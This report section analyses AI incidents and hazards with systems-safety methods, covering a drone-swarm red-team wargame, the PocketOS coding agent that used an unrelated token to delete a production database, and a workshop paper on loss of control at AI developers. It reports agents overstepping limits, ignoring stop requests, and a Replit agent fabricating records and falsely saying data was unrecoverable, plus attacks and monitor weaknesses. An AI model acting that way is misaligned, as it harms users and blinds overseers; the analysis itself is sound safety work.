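The defending team used STPA-Sec. The attacking team had incomplete knowledge of the system and used a modified version:

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Identify what to prevent | Choose which of them to cause |
| Control structure | Draw the system | Work out what any system of this kind has to do |
| Unsafe control actions | Find those that lead to hazards | Do the same with incomplete knowledge |
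| Scenarios | Find possible attacks, and favour defences that work against several | Find attacks that would work on several designs, and decide what to learn about the target first |

The attackers concluded that any such system must plan a mission, avoid obstacles, turn the plan into actions, keep each drone stable on its route, and recognise and remember what it should report. The defenders' system had all five responsibilities. Keeping the design secret would therefore have hidden little about the possible targets, though it could still have hidden how well the defenders had protected each one.

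Both teams identified the same four losses: death or injury, damage to equipment, failure to defend the base, and the release of sensitive information. The hazards they identified also largely matched. Walsh and colleagues expected this because hazards don't depend on how engineers build a system. But the two teams used versions of the same method, which may explain some of the agreement.

The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers found, a drone that becomes uncontrollable. This omission is serious because the method treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts also derive unsafe control actions from hazards, so a missing hazard can leave gaps in every later step. The defenders had listed drones flying too close to other objects, which would cover some of the consequences, but not a drone that flies away without coming near anything.

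A checklist might have helped, since Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, found that even experts struggle to list hazards from scratch. Working at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, they built on Schulker's analysis to help the US Defense Department test language models that look up documents before answering. They offer six scenarios that a team can adapt, such as a poor answer that nobody notices or a user who relies on the system too much.

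A checklist can also have gaps. The malicious person in these scenarios is a user of the system. None of the scenarios includes an outsider who plants text in the documents the system looks up, which is how the attack on the GitHub agent worked.

### Three ways to avoid an alert

Walsh and colleagues describe three of the attacks in detail. All three are meant to cause the same unsafe control action, in which a drone does not issue an alert when an unidentified person is present.

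| Attack | Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders dress as friendly forces, for whom the system must not issue alerts | Friendly forces carry tags that the system can recognise | The attack fails |
| Intruders wear patterns that confuse the computer vision model | The defenders considered training the model to resist such patterns, or processing the images first | Needs practical testing |
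| Intruders create a distraction that draws the drone off its route | None | The attack succeeds |

The tags defeat the disguise because the system no longer relies on appearance to identify who is friendly. They work only if intruders can't get or copy one.

In the third attack, the system does what its designers intended. The computer vision model reports something ambiguous, and the drone automatically goes to investigate, leaving part of the perimeter unwatched. A red team that tested only the vision model's accuracy would miss this problem, because the model makes no mistake.

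A suitable constraint would require the swarm to keep the whole perimeter in view while any drone investigates. Sending a replacement drone might not be enough, because the attackers also proposed distracting two drones at once. The designers would need to limit how many drones can leave their routes at the same time, and have the system alert the operator when the swarm reaches that limit.

### The results

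The attackers proposed 21 attacks:

- 20 were relevant to the defenders' system, and one was not.
- The defenders had anticipated 10 and had not anticipated 11.
- 10 succeeded at least in part, and 11 failed. The chart of results appears to show three full successes and seven partial ones.

The attackers did well to produce 20 relevant attacks without full knowledge of the design. Walsh and colleagues list 20 of the attacks by name, and only two directly target the language model. One puts instructions in the physical surroundings for the system to pick up, and the other corrupts the model's memory with false detections. Several more target the recognition of people and objects. The rest include interfering with navigation or radio links, draining a drone's battery, and sending the operator more alerts than one person can handle.

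Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec gives red teams a more complete view of a system. The list of attacks supports this, but no second red team worked without the method for comparison. Drones have batteries, radios and navigation systems that any experienced attacker would consider, so some of the variety in the attacks may come from the choice of system.

They also conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. The defenders anticipated 10 of the 21 attacks, even though they knew the design and the attackers did not. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say whether 10 is a good result, since defenders using another method might have anticipated five or 15. But completing an STPA-Sec analysis did not give this team a full list of the attacks it faced.

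The totals don't show how many of the successful attacks the defenders had anticipated. If they had anticipated most of them, they needed better defences; otherwise, they needed a better analysis.

The teams also seem to have judged the outcomes largely without running tests, as with the unresolved attack on the vision model. Walsh and colleagues say that one benefit of wargames is identifying which defences need real tests. Such tests could change the totals in either direction. The tags might be unreadable at night, or the drones might ignore the distraction.

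## The PocketOS database deletion: access that nobody had decided to grant

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database, although nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to delete anything. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the facts come from two interested parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, which hosted the database, gave his company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

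### The deletion and the recovery

PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool that runs AI agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Crane describes these events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before customers see them, and a credential did not match.
2. The agent set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
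3. To do so it needed a token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. The agent sent a single volumeDelete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's software carried it out immediately.

The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. Crane says both were gone in nine seconds.

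Sources disagree about the date and about how much PocketOS lost. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page also gives 24 April. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), under 27 April, by which time the story had spread.

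Crane's post reported that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, but this was out of date within days. In ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the announcement to 27 April, perhaps because of time zones, and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway also says it restored everything. The OECD entry, which is AI-generated, still lists "significant data loss".

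Before the recovery, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Four controllers

The CAST analysis below is this report's own reconstruction from public statements. It uses the five steps Walsh and colleagues applied to the model used to select patients for extra care.

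The loss is that rental firms cannot serve their customers. The hazard is that the production database is missing and PocketOS has no recent copy it can restore. Inverting the hazard gives two constraints. Nothing may delete the production database unless an authorised person has chosen to. If the database disappears, PocketOS must be able to restore a recent copy before customers need it.

In the control structure, PocketOS is at the top and gives the agent its tasks. Cursor passes on the agent's commands and can refuse them. Railway is below Cursor and controls the stored data. PocketOS also commands Railway directly by creating tokens and choosing backup settings.

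| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Decide what the agent can reach, and keep usable backups | Tasks, project rules, tokens, backup settings | The agent's messages, Railway's dashboard and documentation | The token can only change domains. The backups will survive an accident |
| Cursor | Keep the agent's commands within what the user wants | Instructions to the model, requests for approval, refusals | The text of each command | Not public |
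| Agent | Finish the staging task without affecting anything else | Commands, including requests to Railway | Error messages, files, replies from Railway | The volume belongs to staging only |
| Railway | Delete only what the customer wants deleted, and keep data recoverable | Issuing tokens, accepting or refusing requests, restoring data | The request and its token | A valid token means that the customer wants this |

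The agent's entry under "process model" comes from its own explanation, which Crane requested after the deletion. A fuller diagram would place Anthropic, which trained the model, above the agent. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic or Cursor. Leib's article credits Cursor with new safeguards, but the blog post it cites describes safeguards at Railway.

### Why each one's behaviour made sense

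PocketOS had taken precautions. It used what Crane calls the best model on sale and gave it explicit safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Railway's form for creating tokens had no warning that a token for managing domains could also delete volumes, and Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known. PocketOS did have some warning about the backups, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes them. But Railway also promoted those backups as protection for customers' data, and a small company had little reason to look for the exception.

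An investigator would need to know whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, but Crane doesn't say. Asking for approval of every command makes a tool slow to use, and users tire of the requests. A filter also has trouble recognising this kind of deletion, because the command was an ordinary web request whose effect depended on one word in it.

The investigator can ask what in the agent's instructions and feedback made the deletion a likely next step. Engineers often repair a test environment by deleting part of it and rebuilding it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an Amazon coding tool that chose to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. At PocketOS, the agent received nothing that contradicted its guess before it deleted the volume, and it didn't check which environment the volume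 belonged to, although it could have.

Railway had built its API for deployment scripts. A programmer decides what a script should do before it runs, so Railway's software carried out any request with a valid token. People who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway's design did not account for agents, which use the API as scripts do but make decisions on the spot, as people at the dashboard do.

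Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions, but no one had decided to give it that access. PocketOS had stored the token for another purpose, Railway's form made the broadest token the easiest to create, and Cursor let the agent read the file. Stix and colleagues warned about this problem, in which a forgotten permission becomes usable once something new can reach it.

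### What nobody could see

The knowledge needed to stop the deletion was spread across the control structure. PocketOS knew how much the database mattered but not that the token could delete it. The agent had the task in its context but no reliable information about the volume. Cursor could read the command but couldn't see what the token allowed. Railway could look up both the token and the volume, but it couldn't tell that the request came from an agent repairing a test environment.

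The second constraint, on recovery, failed for a different reason. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, so a recent copy existed. But Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also removed the backups from view in Railway's dashboard, so they looked unavailable. More than 30 hours later, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS went back to its three-month-old copy.

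Cooper says his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion. He quotes a reply, but complains in the same post that Cooper had not responded publicly. If Railway had started the recovery on Friday afternoon and taken the same 30 minutes, the rental firms would have had their records on Saturday. Much of the harm therefore came after the agent had finished, from poor feedback about the backups.

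### Instructions and enforced constraints

As with the calendar agent's rules, an instruction in a prompt works only if the model complies, unlike a constraint enforced by a separate program. Crane calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and wants the checks in the API, the tokens and the code that handles deletions.

The rule the agent quoted afterwards banned destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. A capable model can extend a rule to similar cases, but this one did so only when explaining itself after the deletion.

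An agent can also lose an instruction. Huang describes a Meta researcher who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She repeatedly messaged it to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she shut the program down by hand.

Enforced constraints can also fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after its user told it to run nothing. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in how Cursor enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading. Railway's 48-hour delay worked as designed, but it applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. Railway could have covered every route by putting the delay in the code that deletes volumes, which all deletions have to use.

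### Which constraints would have prevented the loss

| Level | Constraint | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The agent must not be able to read any credential that can change production | Prevents the deletion |
| PocketOS | PocketOS must keep a recent copy of its data with another provider | Leaves a short outage |
| Cursor | Cursor must get approval before the agent uses a credential that the user did not supply for the task | Prevents the deletion if the user reads the request |
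| Agent | The agent must confirm which environment a volume belongs to before deleting it | Prevents the deletion if the model complies |
| Railway | A token must allow only the operations its owner selected | Prevents the deletion |
| Railway | Every deletion must be reversible for 48 hours, by any route | Leaves a short outage |
| Railway | Railway must tell a customer promptly which backups exist | Shortens the outage |

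Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway tokens can be limited. Crane writes that every token has full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS had used the broadest kind. These limits might not have helped, because they restrict where a token works, and PocketOS needed to restrict what the token could do. If the domains belonged to the production system, a token limited to production could still have deleted the production database. Railway also offers finer permissions, but through a login system designed for third-party apps.

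Crane also wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, wouldn't ensure this because an agent can do that as easily as a person. A message to someone's phone would work if the agent can't read it.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups, and is reviewing how it presents the choice of token. The delay would have let PocketOS recover its data, because people there noticed the loss at once. But a delay that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday, and if an agent deleted a rarely used archive, people might not notice until Monday. To prevent that, Railway would need to tell the owner about each pending deletion, as Google should have done with its quota cuts.

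Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. The fixed set limits what an agent can do through the server, but the PocketOS agent went directly to the API with a token from a file, and any agent that finds such a token can still do the same. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

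### The Replit deletion

A similar accident had happened nine months earlier, in July 2025. An agent made by Replit, which offers programming tools and hosting, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, Fortune). The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had written his main restrictions in capital letters. Huang reports that the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users to hide the damage. It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data.

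In both cases a written instruction was the main barrier between the agent and the live data, and the customer at first believed the data was lost. In the Replit case, the agent itself gave the false feedback that the data could not be recovered, so a user who relied on it would not have tried a recovery that was possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. The separation is an enforced constraint that addresses the same hazard that PocketOS faced. Replit could introduce it quickly because it supplied both the agent and the hosting. PocketOS had bought these from different companies, neither of which could see or change the whole structure.

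### Was the model's judgement the main fault?

Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's API needed changing but attributes much of the failure to the agent. The agent had no instruction to delete a database and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. A person knows that production and staging are different even when an API treats them alike, and usually stops to ask for help after a mistake.

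There is a good case for this reading. Many engineers have a password on their computer that could be used to destroy their employer's data, but very few would search unrelated files for one because a test had failed. Railway's API had always run authenticated requests without further checks, and its customers had built their scripts around that. The new factor was an agent that improvised. The Amazon, Meta and Replit cases involved different products, which suggests a weakness common to many agents. However, Railway has an interest in this explanation and has not published how often people or scripts accidentally deleted volumes before.

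If the model's judgement was the main fault, developers should train agents to stop when a credential fails and not to use credentials they were not given, developers should test for this before release, and customers should choose models by the test results. If the control structure was the main fault, hosting companies should limit what each token can do and make deletions reversible, and customers should check what their agents can access.

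Walsh and colleagues conclude from their CAST work that AI incidents have causes beyond the AI. CAST examines every controller, so it will nearly always produce that finding, and it doesn't measure how much each one contributed. The stronger argument for changing the control structure at PocketOS is practical. Crane was already using a leading model, so switching models that month could not have given him much better judgement, whereas Railway changed its API within days. Anyone can test whether a deletion is now reversible, but no comparable test can establish that a model will never guess.

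Better judgement by the agent would still protect companies that have never checked their tokens. An enforced constraint covers only the risks someone has anticipated, and the PocketOS agent found its token in a place nobody had thought to check.

### An official definition of a control incident

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave events of this kind a name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices. The document uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI), so its "SI agents" are AI agents in the ordinary sense.

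An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal summary in the National Law Review, defines a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

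The PocketOS deletion seems to fit this definition. Nobody directed it, and it went well outside the agent's task, which was in staging. The agent held a valid token, but under the definition, an action isn't part of the task just because a token permits it. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, though its practices may also apply to those who deploy them.

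Like STAMP's broad sense of losing control, the definition doesn't require harm. In July 2026 AISI found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues for reporting such cases in a standard form, so that other organisations can learn from them before anyone suffers a loss.

Unlike STAMP, the definition excludes attacks. The GitHub agent that published private data was following a stranger's instructions, so its action would not count. An STPA-Sec analysis would cover cases with or without an attacker. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects to the exclusion from the point of view of the organisations that agents harm. It counts about 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents from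 four AI companies between July and October 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, and says about half reached an outside party.

### What investigators need from the logs

An investigator can't tell whether an action was uninstructed without knowing what the agent read before it acted. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into properties of the system, such as its training data; circumstances, such as a prompt injection; and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. They say investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used.

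There is much less public evidence on PocketOS, mainly one command and the agent's answer when Crane asked why it had run that command. A language model can write a plausible explanation of an action without any record of what caused the action. Eurasia Review makes the same point about agents in general and says their explanations can't replace tool logs and access records.

The difference affects the remedy. A clear label on each volume might have stopped the agent if it mistook the volume for a staging one, but would not have helped if it never considered the question. The messages and reasoning from before the deletion could help show which happened. Running the task again might not, since participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the discussion).

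The agencies recommend time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs of tool calls, reasoning and rejected actions. They also want people to verify the key facts, and models from a different family to cross-check them. In TechRadar, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that the document lists the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network as layers to monitor, but omits the API tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial reason to find gaps, but this one matters in the PocketOS case. A log kept by Railway, out of the agent's reach, could show that a token previously used only for domains had suddenly deleted a volume.

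## A coding agent inside an AI company: three methods compared

AI companies deliberately give their own coding agents the kind of production access that PocketOS gave its agent by accident, because the agents help write, run and test the software for building new models. If one of these agents goes wrong, it may damage the monitoring and tests that would have revealed the problem.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues apply STPA and two related methods to this situation. They study a generic AI developer, pieced together from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, laws in California and the EU, and research on AI control. Mylius had already applied STPA to an AI company in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, and found organisational and human causes as well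 as technical ones.

For this setting, Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can't reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or releases in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company that needs an hour to stop an agent doesn't control it if the harm happens within that hour.

They considered estimating probabilities instead, but there is no agreed way to break a loss of control into steps and no catastrophic case from which to take a rate. Fault trees and similar methods assume that some part fails or that a clear event starts the trouble, and a gradual loss of control may involve neither. They chose these three methods:

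| Method | Question | Starting material |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Which commands could be unsafe, and why would a controller give them? | A control structure |
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Does the plan for the system include everything that control requires? | A written description of how people intend to run the system |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Could ordinary variation in the work cause harm even if every control works? | A map of activities and how they depend on each other |

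### The company and its safeguards

The boundary of the system is the boundary of the company. Society is outside it, so the analysis counts a stolen model as the company's loss and leaves out what the thief might do to everyone else. Within the boundary, Carlucci and colleagues assume the company has reasonable safeguards:

- Security: the company limits outgoing data, divides its network into zones, and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets. These measures should stop outside criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not a hostile state.
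- Monitoring: an AI model reads the agents' sessions and flags suspicious ones, a second stage filters and summarises the flags, and a small team reads some of the results.
- Human review: people review an agent's code before it enters the shared codebase, and usually approve any command that is not on a permitted list.
- Restricted environments: at least some agents run in sandboxes that limit what they can reach.
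- Reporting: employees can report worrying behaviour, and an incident team investigates.

The monitoring figures come from company documents of early 2026. OpenAI reported that a monitor covered about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that review took about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week. Carlucci and colleagues want to know which risks remain at a company that has all these safeguards, and don't claim that every developer does.

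The company faces six possible losses: intellectual property, the integrity of its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue or share value, its legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure and code. The analysis focuses on intellectual property and human control. Unlike the others, human control can be lost without any single dramatic event.

Eight hazards can lead to these losses:

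| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| H-2 | The company uses the agent's output without an effective independent check |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person |
| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy |
| H-5 | The agent is working on a problem beyond what anyone has validated it for |
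| H-6 | The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene |
| H-7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it |
| H-8 | The company depends on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or rollback |

The assumed company already seems to be in state H-3, since two automated stages decide which sessions its reviewers see. No team could read everything its agents do, so the company can hardly avoid this state, and by Leveson and Thomas's rules H-3 should not count as a hazard. A more useful hazard would be that nobody checks what the filters discard. The company could prevent that by having people read a random sample of unfiltered sessions.

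### Three controllers and seven commands

The control structure has the company's safety and security oversight at the top, a software engineer below, then the agent, and the codebase at the bottom.

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an instance of the agent; replace its output with a trusted model's |
| Software engineer | Stop an instance; give instructions by chat; change the agent's permissions |
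| Agent | Write code; run shell commands |

Carlucci and colleagues checked these seven control actions against the four types and listed 22 unsafe control actions. None concerns how long a command lasts, so the list misses at least one case. The overseers could stop a command too soon by replacing a faulty agent's output with a trusted model's and then switching back before anyone has corrected the fault.

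### One hazard from start to finish

The paper follows H-4, the mismatch between safeguards and the model, through the whole analysis. Two constraints come from it:

- The company must keep its safeguards and oversight at or above the level that the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy demand.
- If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

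The first constraint depends on knowing the model's actual capabilities, which sandbagging can hide. The problem with the second is that none of the seven commands in the control structure strengthens a safeguard, though the engineer can reduce the agent's permissions and the overseers can stop it. The analysts therefore had no reason to ask what happens if a more capable model arrives and nobody tightens the monitoring, although that is the most direct way for this hazard to arise.

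They traced the hazard to a different command, the overseers' order to stop the agent, which comes too late, after the agent has already produced dangerous or harmful output. The stop command is a safeguard, and it does not match the agent if it works more slowly than the agent can do damage. H-6, the hazard about speed, fits this unsafe control action at least as well, but the appendix does not link the two.

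Two of the scenarios that could lead to the late stop involve delay. In one, the overseers correctly see that they should act, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning waits in a queue or gets lost before it reaches them.

It helps to separate delays caused by late feedback from those caused by procedure, because they have different remedies. Suppose a coding session ends at 10:00 with a harmful change in it, and the agent begins its next task. A reviewer sees the alert at 10:30 but needs a manager's consent to stop an agent on important work, which comes at 11:00. Late feedback and procedure each account for half of the hour's delay. Letting the reviewer stop the agent without consent would save 30 minutes. To save the other 30, the company would have to monitor sessions as they happen, or hold back each change until the monitor has examined it.

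The full analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios, too detailed for such a simple control structure, so Carlucci and colleagues grouped them into general types. Their text gives the number of types as about 30, and the appendix lists 35:

| Where the trouble lies | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | 10 | An engineer stops checking the agent's work because it has been good so far |
| Feedback | 9 | A real warning is buried among routine data |
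| Path of the command | 7 | An engineer reduces the agent's permissions, but an old credential still works |
| Controlled process | 9 | Automated systems have already passed on the harmful output when the stop command arrives |

The feedback and controlled-process examples also apply to the late stop. A faster decision would not help in the controlled-process example, because stopping an agent does not undo changes that other software has already picked up.

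### STECA: gaps in the published plans

STPA needs a fairly detailed design. STECA, which Cody Fleming developed at MIT in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (2015), works on a "concept of operations", a document that describes in ordinary language who will run a planned system and how. The analyst turns the text into control loops and examines them in three ways, which Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, illustrate with a US plan for managing aircraft:

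- Does someone have responsibility for every safety constraint, and does any other goal conflict with it? The plan told air traffic controllers to keep aircraft apart and also to keep each one on its agreed path. The goals conflict when the path leads towards another aircraft, so the plan needed a rule that separation comes first.
- Is each control loop complete, with a goal, a means of acting and feedback?
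- Do controllers who share a process coordinate? Under the plan, an aircraft could receive flight paths from both air traffic control and its airline.

AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from enacted law and the companies' safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards. They recorded anything these sources did not specify as an absence instead of guessing. The result has 15 active controllers, 21 control relationships, and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies.

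The companies describe their monitoring and access controls in some detail. Most of the gaps in these controls concern speed or breadth. For example, a 30-minute review may be too slow to keep up with an agent. The documents contain much less about who makes and maintains the rules.

First, four control actions have no named controller. The sources don't identify who maintains the policy on what the model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who can pause or restrict a model when confidence in it falls, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, already requires the risk assessment and the incident reports.

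Second, the documents name four mechanisms that enforce rules (access control, the list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and sandboxes) but not the people who write the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that a long series of small exceptions has made the rules much looser.

Third, a senior safety officer can expand a model's use by authorising temporary internal deployment before a full audit, and Carlucci and colleagues find no counterpart with authority to reduce it. Their table shows that the same officer can restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale up, so the only missing counterpart is someone who can pull back a model already in use.

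Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in public documents may not exist inside the company. A developer may have a manager responsible for each of these tasks and see no reason to publish the fact. But a regulator can't confirm that from outside, so each gap gives the regulator a specific question to ask. The method's second pass compares the plans with research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, but the paper gives no tally of the results. Its findings therefore concern what companies have published, not how they behave.

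### FRAM: harm from ordinary work

Erik Hollnagel's FRAM starts from the idea that work succeeds and fails for the same reasons. *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* explains that people never have quite the time, staff or information that a procedure assumes, so they adjust. Each adjustment is usually harmless, but several can reinforce one another and have a far larger effect than any would alone. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

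An analyst lists the activities in a system, notes how each one's result can vary, and maps how the activities depend on each other. *Introduction to FRAM* describes the last step as finding ways to monitor the combined effect, so that people can reduce harmful variation or encourage useful variation.

Carlucci and colleagues model four main activities: a developer works with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring team checks the sessions afterwards. Two background activities supply computing infrastructure and set policies, which affect all four main activities at once. The risk score from monitoring can arrive after a reviewer has already accepted the code. The researchers use this model to derive four ways a sound control structure could degrade.

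The first is correlated drift. Over several months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check but no more time. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce control.

To see how much this could matter, suppose four checks each independently miss 10% of harmful changes (the numbers here are invented). One harmful change in 10,000 then gets past all four. If each check gets worse and misses 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through. If the checks also come to miss the same changes, as they might when one policy shapes them all, up to 3,000 in 10,000 could get through.

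The second way is sudden. The company upgrades its model overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one.

In the third, the agent's code gradually fills the codebase. The agent reads it to learn how to do its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what looks normal. After some months even the tests may reflect the agent's judgement, so a consistent bias in its work would also affect the tests that should catch it.

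The fourth concerns the explanation that an agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it, and may not ask whether the company should want what the code does. This can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

Carlucci and colleagues dropped two other patterns. One, about data leaving the company, was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards, and the other was ordinary software quality management. They also had to adapt the method, because FRAM assumes that technology behaves predictably, while an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's. Even with that change, FRAM treats variation as the result of people and machines doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately works around its controls. An analyst worried about that would need STPA-Sec or a similar method.

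### What STPA misses about gradual drift

Two of the STPA analysis's 35 scenario types describe drift: a controller comes to trust the agent too much, or gets so used to false alarms that it stops reacting to real ones. In both, a single controller changes until it gives, or fails to give, a particular command. An analyst who works through the commands one at a time has no step for noticing that several controls are weakening together while each is still acceptable. The analyst may have no unsafe control action to write down until one of those controls clearly fails.

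The slow change in the codebase is hard to find for the same reason, since no single contribution from the agent is unsafe. The other two patterns suit STPA better. Releasing a model before anyone has recalibrated the monitors is a command given in the wrong order. A reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation has feedback that is not independent of the agent. The analysts could have found both patterns if their seven commands had included releasing a model and approving code. Part of the difference between the methods therefore comes from the diagrams. The STPA diagram had three controllers, and the STECA model had 15.

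Leveson has long regarded drift as a main cause of accidents. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes how organisations move towards higher risk as people relax controls under competing pressures. The 1984 gas release at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, was one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Before the release, someone had switched off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous chemical cool, probably to save money. Staff then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed any early warning.

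Leveson's remedy is to record the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and check whether they still hold. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she distinguishes planned changes, which need a proper safety review, from unplanned ones, which need indicators that an assumption may no longer hold. A model upgrade is a planned change, and correlated drift is an unplanned one. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas covers such indicators in a separate chapter from the four steps of basic STPA, so a team that completes only those steps can easily leave the indicators out.

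Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies track several figures over time. Each can serve as a check on an assumption, although the pairing here is not theirs:

| Assumption | Figure to track |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have time to examine the agents' code properly | Volume of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews |
| Overseers can act on an alert in time | Time from alert to intervention |
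| The monitor sees nearly everything the agents do | Share of activity covered |
| Exceptions to the rules are few and temporary | Number and age of exceptions |

Current regulation generally requires companies to publish their safety frameworks but not figures like these. Some of these figures could help an attacker, for example by showing how much activity goes unmonitored. Carlucci and colleagues therefore suggest that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

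An AI company that tracks its exceptions also needs someone with the authority to withdraw them. Two years before the Bhopal accident, an audit reported most of the practices that led directly to it, but nobody corrected them. The published frameworks don't specify who should have the authority to withdraw exceptions.

### How far the findings can be trusted

Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents. This matters most for FRAM, which is meant for studying how people actually work, but the documents describe how companies intend the work to be done. Nobody has confirmed that any of the hazards or patterns occur at a real AI company. Other analysts might have drawn a different control structure from the same documents.

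The paper doesn't rank its findings because it has no data on how often anything happens, and estimates without data would look more precise than they are. That reason is sound, but without a ranking, a company has 35 types of scenario and no indication of which to deal with first. A developer could set priorities using its own incident records and review figures.

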